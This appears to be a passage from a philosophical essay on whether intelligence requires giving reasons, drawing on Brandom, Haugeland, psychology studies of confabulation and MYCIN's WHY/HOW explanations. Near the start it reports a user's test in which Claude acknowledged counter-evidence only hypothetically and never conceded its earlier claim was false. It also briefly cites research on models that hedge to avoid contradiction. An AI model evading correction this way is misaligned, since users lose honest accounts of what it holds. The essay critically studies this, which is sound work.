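In his next prompt, Muhammad used the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy" and asked Claude to reconsider. Claude accepted that these were serious concerns but said that they strengthened the case for regulation, as with social media and dating apps. Muhammad objects that manipulation should have weakened the appeal to free choice, since profit-seeking companies would be shaping the choices. Claude didn't revisit that appeal or explain why exploiting people's loneliness calls for regulation rather than a ban.

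In the last prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions significantly increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude agreed that this would "directly contradict" the benefits it had described and would make prohibition "more defensible". But it treated the finding mostly as hypothetical and never said its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude was better at describing how a rational speaker would revise a view than at revising its own.

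Muhammad acknowledges that this is one short exchange with one model. He also had no human participants for comparison. In the last prompt, Claude had no evidence for the studies except the user's stipulation, and a careful person might also say "if that's true, I was wrong" and wait to see them. John does much the same in the tie shop when he says that a tie looks green, and Brandom treats this as competent use of language. Muhammad answers that he objects only to caution that allows Claude to describe a defeat without ever accepting one. To distinguish that from ordinary caution, he would need to show Claude evidence that it had good reason to accept.

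The complaint would be stronger against a model that hedged everything, but Claude did make a claim in its original answer. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) shows that, in tests of logical reasoning, a model can avoid every contradiction by giving a low probability both to a conclusion and to its negation. The paper therefore introduces a separate score for willingness to take a position. This "commitment" is a technical measure, much thinner than Brandom's, but it captures the worry that a speaker who never claims anything can never be wrong. Models can also claim too much. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) examines text that states a claim more strongly than its support allows, for example by treating a question as settled. Readers may then use the exaggerated claim as a premise in their own reasoning.

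Muhammad considers the objection that many people would have responded as Claude did. He replies that when people fail in this way, others can later return to what they said and make them revise it, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier words. He quotes Brandom's view that no pattern of moves by a single individual would be enough to give that individual's states inferential content.

This reply weakens the experiment. If no pattern of moves is enough, Claude could not have passed whatever it wrote, even "My claim about comfort was false, and I now support a ban." The exchange is more useful as a test of whether the model can stop relying on a claim after giving it up. A better version would return to the subject twenty questions later and check whether Claude was relying on "genuine comfort" again.

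### Responsibility and intelligence

The philosopher John Haugeland held that responsibility is the defining feature of human intelligence. He explained why in a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, starting from the question of how anything can be about anything else. A diagram is about a machine only because people use it that way, so its meaning is borrowed. Meaning that isn't borrowed requires someone who can be right or wrong about things, as determined by the things themselves.

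Haugeland illustrates this with science. A theory's laws allow some experimental results and exclude others, which puts the theory at risk. But the risk is real only if scientists care when a result conflicts with the theory. He says someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist. Scientists usually resolve the conflict, but occasionally they fail after great effort and have to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland regards facing that possibility as a deeper kind of responsibility.

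Haugeland was confident that computers could not take responsibility. He argued that people can refuse to follow a rule when they think they ought not to follow it, whereas a computer must execute whatever program has the highest priority. This part of his case is weaker, because a person who refuses an order also does so because of processes in her brain. Haugeland dismisses the suggestion that she is just obeying a higher-priority rule as "absurd, and even vile", but gives little argument against it. His account of science is better. Thinkers can be good or bad at noticing that an observation contradicts a theory, and at giving up the theory when nothing else works. These abilities are plausibly part of intelligence, and researchers can test whether a machine has them.

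*Asymmetric Communication* describes its criterion for undertaking commitments as "positional", not behavioural. A speaker must be answerable to other people, which means belonging to a practice in which they can challenge and sanction it, and in which it bears the consequences when it loses an entitlement. The paper says that no behavioural evidence could satisfy this criterion, however capable the system, but it leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

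One way to test whether intelligence requires being answerable for what one says is to make a machine answerable without changing its abilities. Suppose a country passed a law making a language model answerable for its assertions, with a fund in its name to pay damages, and people began to hold it to what it said. The model might then have the position of a speaker, but it would not have become more intelligent, because it would have the same parameters and give the same answers as before. An entity can also be answerable without being intelligent. A shell company with no employees can't think, but it can owe money and lose a lawsuit.

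An inferentialist could reply that a law is not a whole practice of giving and asking for reasons, and that humans acquire concepts only by growing up in such a practice. The second point may well be true. But if a machine could reason just as well without that upbringing, its lack of standing would be a poor reason to call it unintelligent. At most, it would be a reason to say the machine lacked concepts in Brandom's special sense.

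In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) tries to connect responsibility more closely with ability. He argues that competent speakers must be able to learn from their mistakes, and that people teach one another partly through praise, blame and punishment. Machines can't suffer, so they can't experience a sanction as a punishment. But learning from a mistake doesn't require suffering for it. Someone who didn't care about Ben's disapproval could still learn from him that red blackberries aren't ripe. And if suffering were required, sapience would depend on sentience after all.

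Sambrotta starts from the decision by the journal *Nature* and two editors' associations that ChatGPT could not be an author because it "cannot take responsibility" for its work. He thinks this is inconsistent with allowing that a model can make a genuine scientific contribution. But the rule makes sense without his theory of language. If a published result turns out to be wrong, an editor needs someone who will answer questions and issue a correction, however intelligent the model was.

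## People and animals that judge well without giving correct reasons

Some people judge extremely well but cannot say how they do it, and many give reasons that have little to do with what produced their judgements. If people often fail to give correct reasons, the same failure in a machine is little reason to call it unintelligent.

### What chicken sexers know

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Professional sexers open the chick's vent and look at a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals. At their best, the five averaged 99.4 per cent accuracy at 960 chicks an hour.

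Philosophers are interested in chicken sexers because the sexers supposedly have no idea how they tell male chicks from female ones. Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, repeats a story he had heard that the sexers think they rely on sight but actually rely on smell. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one sexer as saying of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

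Biederman and Shiffrar helped explain how people sex chicks. They watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical region on photographs. They noticed the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. The sheet also showed where to look and compared the male's bump to a ball or watermelon and the female's to an upside-down pine tree.

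They then tested the sheet on students and staff from two universities, using 18 photographs, half of which showed males. Novices who read it improved from 60.5 per cent correct to 84 per cent. Another 16 novices, who saw the photographs twice without instructions, fell from 59 per cent to 54. The five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, scored 72 per cent.

This doesn't mean that a minute's reading made the novices better sexers. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bump to see its shape more clearly. The novices would also have had to learn to handle the birds. After reading the instructions, the novices began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the professionals had been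 using much the same cue. The result also counts against Brandom's story, because the photographs gave no smell to go by, though smell might still help with live chicks.

So many of the sexers' judgements had a justifying reason, and some sexers could partly state it. They described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and Carlson agreed with a sketch of the difference. But none of the sexers remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while experts checked the results. A novice who has read the sheet can justify a judgement more clearly than a sexer who "just knew", but it would be silly to call the novice more intelligent for that reason.

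Horsey thinks that the sexers' skill is psychologically ordinary. People recognise chairs and tigers instantly without knowing which features they use. When Britain began training people to identify aircraft in 1940, the enthusiasts who were already good at it couldn't say how they had learned to do it. Experienced bird-watchers can identify a distant bird by its general look, or "jizz", but usually want to verify the identification. Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came close, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. Someone who can name the features that distinguish a species is better prepared to identify a bird like that.

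### Ryle's regress and a test of crows

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that people can act intelligently without first reasoning about how to act. If intelligent action always required such reasoning, a chess player would have to consider a rule before she could make an intelligent move. She could do this badly, for example by choosing a rule that has nothing to do with the position on the board, so her considering would have to be intelligent too. It would then require earlier reasoning about how to consider, which would require still earlier reasoning, and so on without end, so she could never move. One of Ryle's examples of intelligent action without prior reasoning is a witty person who makes good jokes but can't state any rules for making them.

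The regress argument works against anyone who says that a machine isn't intelligent because it didn't reason before it answered. The reason-giving criterion is slightly different, since it requires a thinker to be able to justify an answer, perhaps only afterwards and only if asked. A chess player can explain her move after the game without any regress. The regress would return only if each justification needed a further justification before it could count.

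Animals are a harder case for the criterion because they can't justify their choices. In 2014 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues tested six New Caledonian crows on a problem from one of Aesop's fables, in which a thirsty bird raises the water in a jug by dropping stones into it. After teaching the crows to drop stones, the researchers put food out of reach in tubes and gave the birds a choice of tubes or objects. The crows preferred a tube of water to a tube of sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones, and a high water level to a low one. They failed when they had to consider the width of the tubes, and when a hidden connection made the water rise in a different tube from the one that received the stone.

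The failures suggest that the crows didn't have a general understanding of the physics of displacement. They may also have learned some of their preferences during the test, because each useful stone visibly brought the food closer. But they were sensitive to several features that matter, which a fixed habit of dropping stones wouldn't explain. If this is intelligence, giving reasons isn't necessary for every kind of intelligence. A defender of the criterion could say that the crows solve problems without concepts, but should then allow that a machine might do the same.

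### Knowledge without reasons

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. They required justification in order to exclude lucky guesses, as when a traveller tosses a coin to choose the road to Athens and happens to be right. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman did much to develop in the 1970s, excludes lucky guesses by requiring instead that a reliable process produced the belief, so a true belief can be knowledge even when the believer can give no reasons for it.

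Brandom accepts that people can sometimes know something without being able to give reasons for it. He imagines an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by sight. She can't name any feature that separates them and doesn't trust her impressions, so she always runs chemical tests before publishing. Her colleagues have noticed that her impressions are nearly always right. When the tests confirm an impression, it seems reasonable for her colleagues to say that she already knew which kind of fragment it was.

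The example depends on the expert not believing that she is reliable. If she did, she could say, "It looks Toltec to me, and I'm usually right about this", and Brandom would count that as a reason. Real chicken sexers can say something similar. Hatcheries kept careful records, and one in the 1960s paid a cent for each correctly sexed chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer with a 99 per cent record therefore has a good reason to believe any particular judgement. But the reason is the same for every chick, and a machine with a known error rate could give it too. If it is enough to justify the sexer's answers, an X-ray program that printed its accuracy beside each diagnosis would also have justified its answers.

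Brandom's main reply to reliabilism is that knowledge without reasons is possible in particular cases but not for a whole community. When the pottery expert's colleagues call her reliable, they infer from her impression that the fragment is probably Toltec. People who never gave reasons couldn't make that inference, so they couldn't distinguish reliable members from unreliable ones. They would be like measuring instruments that nobody reads. Brandom adds that these people's states wouldn't even be beliefs, for the same reason that the parrot's squawk isn't a claim.

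That seems plausible, but it is a conclusion about a community's practice as a whole, so the pottery expert could still know things that only her colleagues can defend.

Freedman (2008), in *Traumatic Blocking and Brandom's Oversight*, agrees about whole communities but objects to Brandom calling the individual cases "fringe phenomena". Her example is a survivor of sexual violence who firmly and correctly believes that a certain man is violent but cannot access the memories that would support her belief. Even if the memories return, the people around her may deny that such things happen, which makes it hard for her to trust her own judgement. Because sexual violence is widespread, Freedman concludes that knowledge without available reasons is common.

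Psychologists disagree about whether people block out traumatic memories, so this part of the argument is uncertain. Her point about self-doubt helps to explain why ordinary forgetting would be a weaker example. Someone who has forgotten where she learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can still say that she is usually right about capitals, but a survivor who has lost confidence in herself can't appeal to her own reliability. Even if such cases are common, they may depend on other beliefs that people can defend, which is all that Brandom's claim about communities requires.

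Brandom also doubts that reliability is an objective fact about a believer. In one of Goldman's examples, a man looks at a real barn in a county full of convincing barn facades. He correctly believes it is a barn, but he would have believed the same of a facade. In Brandom's version, the county has 999 facades and one barn, so the man's eyesight is an unreliable guide to barns there. If the other 99 counties in the state contain only real barns, his eyesight is reliable across the state, but it is unreliable across the country if the other states are full of facades. Brandom thinks no fact determines which area is the right one to consider.

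Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies with an account based on conditional probabilities. The man's belief is "sensitive" if he would probably not hold it when no barn was there. In that situation he would be facing either a facade or an obviously empty place, so

sensitivity = P(no belief | facade) × P(facade | no barn) + P(no belief | empty) × P(empty | no barn).

Suppose that facades fool him 99 per cent of the time and empty places 1 per cent. If nine in ten of the barnless places he might face have facades, the sensitivity is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11. If only one in a hundred has a facade, it is about 0.98. According to Zalabardo, each facade should be weighted by how likely the man is to face it. Distant facades then matter very little, and county borders don't matter in themselves. This is a sensible answer to Brandom, and it implies that the same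 X-ray program may be reliable in one hospital and unreliable in another.

Zalabardo also denies that Brandom's claim about communities shows knowledge without justification to be exceptional. He argues that Brandom has shown at most that people must usually have something they regard as a reason. Traditional justification also requires that the reason be true, that it really support the belief, and that the person have good grounds for accepting both. If I believe that my neighbour is drinking water only because I wrongly think she never touches alcohol, I have a reason to offer but no justification, even if it is water. So people could offer reasons for almost all their beliefs and still be justified in far fewer of them.

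Zalabardo doesn't claim that reliability can replace reasons entirely, and he says that this argument doesn't affect Brandom's view of what makes something a belief. But the argument raises the question of how good people's reasons usually are, which psychologists have studied.

### Stockings, detergent and two cords

Nisbett and Wilson argued in their 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't report what influenced them. In one study, which they ran in a shop as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had made a difference, almost everyone denied it. In another study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also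 favoured the one on the right.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the memorised words raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the words as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

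These people gave wrong reasons in different ways. A student who named Tide and said it was well known gave a good reason for the answer but left out one of its causes. Shoppers who said they chose a pair of stockings for its superior quality did worse. No pair was better than the others, so their reason was false and could not justify the choice.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart for anyone to reach both. The difficult solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. One psychology professor said the idea had come to him complete, with an image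 of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless hint.

The professor had solved the problem and could have explained why a pendulum would work. He couldn't say where the idea came from, but nobody would call him unintelligent for that.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Still, experiments designed to fool people can't show how often people misreport their reasons in daily life. In his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson accepted that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

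### Defending a choice nobody made

In the stockings study, the researchers could tell that position mattered to the group but not which individuals it had influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a way to identify individuals who gave incorrect reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

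Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of the 354 swapped trials, or 13 per cent. Including the trials where they said only afterwards that they had noticed something, they detected no more than 26 per cent. People with unlimited time to choose detected somewhat more of the switches than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Some participants gave reasons that could only have been about the face they had not chosen. One who had picked a blonde woman said it was for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a woman who wasn't smiling. Many explanations were too general to tell which face they described, so the study doesn't show that everyone who missed a swap made up a reason.

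Three people who didn't know which trials involved a swap rated all the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and those of swapped ones, so neither certainty nor detail showed whether people had made the choice they were explaining. In a later experiment, Hall and his colleagues (2010) switched samples of consumer products after people had tasted or smelled them. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

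*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to revive a neglected line of research. It points out that no experimental programme had continued the work of the 1977 article, although that article was perhaps the most cited in recent work on consciousness.

### Better interviews and a disputed target

People may do better when someone helps them describe their choices. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment for a 2013 paper, *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* For some of the choices, an expert interviewer guided participants through a careful description of how they had chosen, and the participants detected the swap in 80 per cent of those cases. The researchers agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that people can become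 aware with the right kind of attention.

The result makes it hard to claim that people have no access to their choices. But someone who has spent several minutes describing a choice may detect a swap just because she remembers the face better, and still not know why she preferred it. People can also be wrong when they reject an outcome. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected faces they had wanted when an incorrect action had led to those faces. A stronger test of interviewing would use a known influence, such as the position of the stockings, and check whether careful questioning led people to mention it.

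*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes a different objection to the stockings study, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the four pairs and that the last one felt smoothest. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may habitually hold off on the first items they see, which would favour the pair on the right. Position could then explain why the last pair felt smoothest, and the shopper's report would be true but incomplete.

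This defends the shopper's honesty well, but it doesn't help predict her next choice. An item's position is more useful for that than its smoothness.

### When looking for reasons makes judgement worse

Asking people to give reasons for a judgement can also change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams and compared the ratings with those of experts. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who only tasted and rated the jams, but 0.11 for those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses, and those who had analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

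According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the psychologists' explanation is that looking for reasons draws attention to features that are easy to notice but don't matter much. A student who has to say something about a jam may mention its lumps and then rate it partly on lumpiness, even though she hadn't minded the lumps when she tasted it.

Disagreeing with an expert about jam is not obviously a mistake, because people are entitled to their own tastes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude doesn't by itself show that thinking about reasons did any harm, and that the new attitude might be better informed. They therefore looked at how people later felt about their choices, and found that students who had listed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks afterwards. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis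 (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, also found in five experiments that deliberation made people's preferences less consistent.

People who are good at some judgements become worse at them when they have to give reasons, so the ability to explain isn't always a sign of the ability to judge. But all of this evidence concerns preferences, and it doesn't show that a mathematician would do better not to think about why a proof works, or a doctor about why a patient has a fever.

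### Which readings exclude people

Boone demanded an explanation for any given decision. If an explanation is a correct account of everything important that caused the decision, almost everyone fails. The people who defended the wrong face were ordinary adults explaining an easy choice they had made moments earlier. If an explanation is a justification, people fail less often, but the shoppers still fail because the stockings they chose between were identical. The chick sexer who "just knew" passes only if his record counts as a reason, in which case a machine with a good record also passes.

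If the criterion requires only a general ability to justify what one says, nearly all adults meet it, including the chicken sexers. All five professionals knew that finding too many females in a tray so far was no reason to call the remaining difficult chicks male, and they sorted the whole batch again if they doubted their work. They reasoned well about their own judgements, even if they could say little about a particular bird. Crows and babies still fail this version of the criterion, so it is more plausible as a condition of conceptual understanding than of intelligence in general.

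A general ability to report causes is harder to assess, because people report some causes well and others badly. Someone who multiplies 23 by 17 in her head can usually say that she added 230 and 161, but she may have no idea that the order of items on a shelf affects what she buys. Researchers have tested whether language models can report what produced their answers, but anyone who requires this of machines should specify which causes they must report.

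The other readings don't exclude people. If giving good reasons is sufficient for intelligence, people who can't give them may still be intelligent in some other way. If giving good reasons is only evidence of intelligence, a sexer's failure to give them counts slightly against him, but his record of correct judgments counts heavily in his favour. Boone excused people because they can argue for their decisions, but the people in the face experiment could argue even for decisions they hadn't made.

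## MYCIN, a medical program that could answer "why"

People who misreport what produced their judgements usually have no record to check, but a computer program can store one. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and recorded each step of a consultation. A doctor could type WHY or HOW and read an explanation drawn from that record. Within their limits, these explanations accurately reported how the program had reasoned.

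### From a goal back to the facts

Doctors often have to start treating a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN asked them about the patient, worked out which organisms were likely and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules that researchers had collected from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives a simple example. If an organism is Gram-negative (it doesn't hold a certain dye) and is a coccus (it is round), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The evidence has a strength of 0.8, where 1 would be certainty.

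MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which starts from a goal and works back to the facts. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that drew conclusions about identity. The *Neisseria* rule needed the result of the Gram stain, so finding that result became a new goal. MYCIN had no rules for this goal, so it prompted the doctor for the result. Other goals, such as finding the organism's category, had rules that could set further goals. The program stored these steps in a tree that recorded which rules it had tried for each goal and why some had failed.

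The researchers built the rules from 60 basic components, each with a template for turning it into English. An explanation was therefore a translation of the rule the program had used, and if a specialist corrected the rule, the explanation changed too. Storing a ready-made explanation beside each part of a program is easier, but Swartout (1981) points out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that programmers can then change the program without updating the text, making the explanation false.

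### One consultation

Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation about an organism from a patient's blood. After fourteen questions, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient caught the infection outside hospital, Rule 37 gives evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

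The doctor types WHY again. MYCIN explains that it needs the category to identify the organism, and prints Rule 3, which compares the organism with members of its category.

She then asks HOW MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites Rule 27, which assigned a strength of 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the alternative that the organism grows only without oxygen. She next asks HOW it determined that the organism is Gram-negative. MYCIN replies, "You said so," and gives the number of the question she had answered.

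Asking WHY took a doctor up the tree of reasoning towards the main goal, and asking HOW took her down towards the evidence. If she doubted the advice, she could keep asking until she found a rule she disagreed with or a fact she had typed wrongly.

She could also ask about conclusions MYCIN hadn't drawn. In another example, a user asks why MYCIN has ruled out *Streptococcus*. MYCIN answers that the only relevant rule requires a coccus. When the user asks why the organism isn't a coccus, MYCIN replies that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

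Whether these answers were faithful depended partly on the programmers, who had written their own knowledge of how MYCIN chose and applied rules into the explanation routines. If they had changed how MYCIN did this but forgotten to update the routines, some of the explanations would have been wrong.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN gave its conclusions certainty factors, numbers that express how strongly the evidence supports them. Shortliffe (1976), in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations*, set out this method. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths a and b, the combined strength is

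a + b × (1 − a).

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* at 0.6 and another supports it at 0.4. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes 40 per cent of that gap:

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76.

The order makes no difference, since 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) is also 0.76, and supporting evidence can never take the total above 1. MYCIN could show a doctor how a total had grown. In one consultation, the certainty that an organism was *E. coli* stood at 0.47 after one rule, 0.55 after a second and 0.74 after a third. By the formula, the second rule closed about 15 per cent of the remaining gap to 1, and the third about 42 per cent.

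A total of 0.76 doesn't mean that 76 out of 100 such patients have *E. coli*. The formula treats the two rules as separate pieces of evidence, so if both relied on the same laboratory result, MYCIN would count that result twice. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, says that many of the rules' strengths mix the likelihood of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing treatment. A doctor who reads "0.8" in an explanation can't tell how much of the number comes from each.

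### A blind comparison with specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked. For each case, the researchers collected ten prescriptions from MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a hospital resident, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged whether each prescription was acceptable, without knowing who had written it or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

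MYCIN scored highest, with 52 of 80 ratings acceptable (65 per cent). The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent and ranged from 42.5 to 62.5, while the student scored 30 per cent. A majority of the judges accepted MYCIN's treatment in seven of the ten cases. It covered every treatable organism, while two of the faculty specialists each missed one and the student missed three.

MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the best specialist, so the result doesn't show that it was better. The study also used only ten cases, and several of the study's authors had helped to develop MYCIN. But the program clearly performed at the level of the Stanford specialists on these cases. Its score would probably have been higher if the judges had agreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected its prescription because they wanted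 to add a second drug.

The judges saw only prescriptions, so MYCIN's explanations contributed nothing to its score.

### What doctors said they wanted

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians what a computer system that gave medical advice should be able to do. The physicians rated 15 statements from −2 to +2. The ability to explain decisions about diagnosis and treatment rated highest, with an average of 1.42, followed by portability and flexibility at 1.14. The physicians didn't insist on perfection, giving average ratings of −0.45 to the demand that a system never make an incorrect diagnosis and −0.25 to the demand that it never make an error in planning treatment.

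These figures don't show that doctors valued explanations more than accuracy, since a doctor could reject the demand for a perfect record and still care more about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice even if it was impressively accurate, but they never asked anyone to choose between an accurate system and one that explained itself. The sample also wasn't typical. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the rest were connected with Stanford. The survey is good evidence that these doctors wanted explanations from a system they might use, but Teach and Shortliffe didn't ask them what would make a system intelligent.

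### Rules without their reasons

Clancey discovered how limited MYCIN's explanations were when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. One rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. Nobody had put this reason into MYCIN, which could advise doctors well without it, so the program could recite the rule but couldn't explain it.

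Typing WHY repeatedly didn't help. In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the user to enter whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY shows that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The second shows that this will help determine whether the patient has received steroids, and the third shows a rule linking steroids to *E. coli* and two other causes of meningitis. The student has now seen three rules but still hasn't learned that steroids weaken the immune system, so that bacteria normally present in the body can cause an infection.

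MYCIN also couldn't explain much of its strategy. It often asked one question before another only because the researchers had entered the rules in that order. It couldn't report this, much like the shoppers who didn't know that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. The order mattered less in MYCIN's case, because it eventually tried all the relevant rules.

Clancey says that physicians also very often can't explain why the rules they follow are correct. When they try, their answers may be slow and tentative. They don't need to think about how tetracycline affects teeth each time they see a child, because the explanation is the same for every child. If we judge MYCIN unintelligent because it doesn't know the reasons behind its rules, we would have to judge many good doctors unintelligent too.

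But the reasons matter when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that the danger of tetracycline is discoloured teeth can decide to prescribe it to a child whose infection might be fatal. Clancey also describes a meningitis outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, which people normally encountered by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area. Someone who understands how it reaches patients can make sense of cases among people who haven't travelled, but MYCIN's rules couldn't diagnose them.

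These examples give some support to treating the ability to give reasons as evidence of intelligence, because they connect knowing the reasons for a rule with solving new problems. A doctor who can justify a rule is more likely to notice when it doesn't apply. The examples don't show that a system must be able to state its reasons to cope with new cases.

### How XPLAIN tried to supply the reasons

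William Swartout faced a similar problem with a program developed at MIT that advised doctors on digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in large doses. Some patients are unusually sensitive to it. The program could report that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when a patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not why high calcium called for a smaller dose. Its explanations also accurately listed steps that mattered only for record-keeping, such as adding a condition to a list, but these were more likely to confuse a doctor than to help.

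In informal trials in 1979, one user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. He compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe successfully without knowing why it includes baking powder. Whoever wrote the recipe may have known the reason, but the recipe doesn't include it.

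His system, XPLAIN, used a second program to write the first (Swartout, 1983). This automatic programmer started from a general goal and broke it down into specific instructions. It used general methods, such as how to anticipate sensitivity to a drug, and stored medical facts, such as that high calcium makes parts of the heart more likely to disrupt its normal rhythm, as digitalis can. It also recorded which methods and facts led to each instruction. When a doctor asked why the program was reducing the dose, XPLAIN could use that record to cite the effect of calcium on the heart.

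Swartout rebuilt major parts of the digitalis program in this way and reports that its explanations were better. People still had to supply the facts and methods, and the explanations could go no deeper than those facts. The program could tell a doctor why calcium affects the heart only if someone had entered the reason. Clancey notes that a full explanation of the tetracycline rule would soon reach the theory of chemical bonding, and human experts don't usually go that far either. Anyone who requires a machine to give reasons should therefore say how many further questions it has to answer.

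### A reasoning machine that few would call clever

MYCIN satisfies Boone's demand for an explanation of any given decision better than most people do. It can name the rules that led to a conclusion and the facts it applied them to, and these often justify the conclusion too. It even has a little of the inferential ability that Brandom's parrot lacks, because it can draw conclusions from the fact that an organism is a coccus and treats "rod" as ruling out "coccus". But its grasp of these concepts is very thin. According to Clancey, its knowledge base contains no explicit statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

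In *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) claim only that MYCIN is one of several programs that "embody some intelligence". Hardly anyone would call MYCIN more intelligent than a large language model that can discuss almost any subject, even though nobody can trace the model's answers through a list of rules. Deleting MYCIN's explanation routines would not obviously make it less intelligent, because it would still ask the same questions and prescribe the same drugs. A defender of the criterion could sensibly reply that MYCIN's intelligence lies in the reasoning its explanations describe, but the explanations would then be evidence of intelligence rather than a requirement for it.

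MYCIN also poses a problem for a ban on deduction. It makes deductions, since it moves from facts to conclusions through explicit steps. People wrote every rule, but nobody decided in advance what the rules would imply about a particular patient. A ban on reasoning through explicit steps would therefore forbid MYCIN but permit the X-ray program. This would be an odd way to improve safety, because doctors can find and correct a bad rule in MYCIN, whereas engineers have had to invent separate methods to explain opaque models.

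A supporter of the ban could exempt machines that only apply rules written by people. Lawmakers have drawn a similar line between such rules and inference. The ban would then depend on who wrote the rules, so it would no longer exclude deduction. The exemption would not guarantee safety either, because a machine that always applied the tetracycline rule would withhold the drug even from a child who might die without it.

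## AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which outplay experts without explaining their moves

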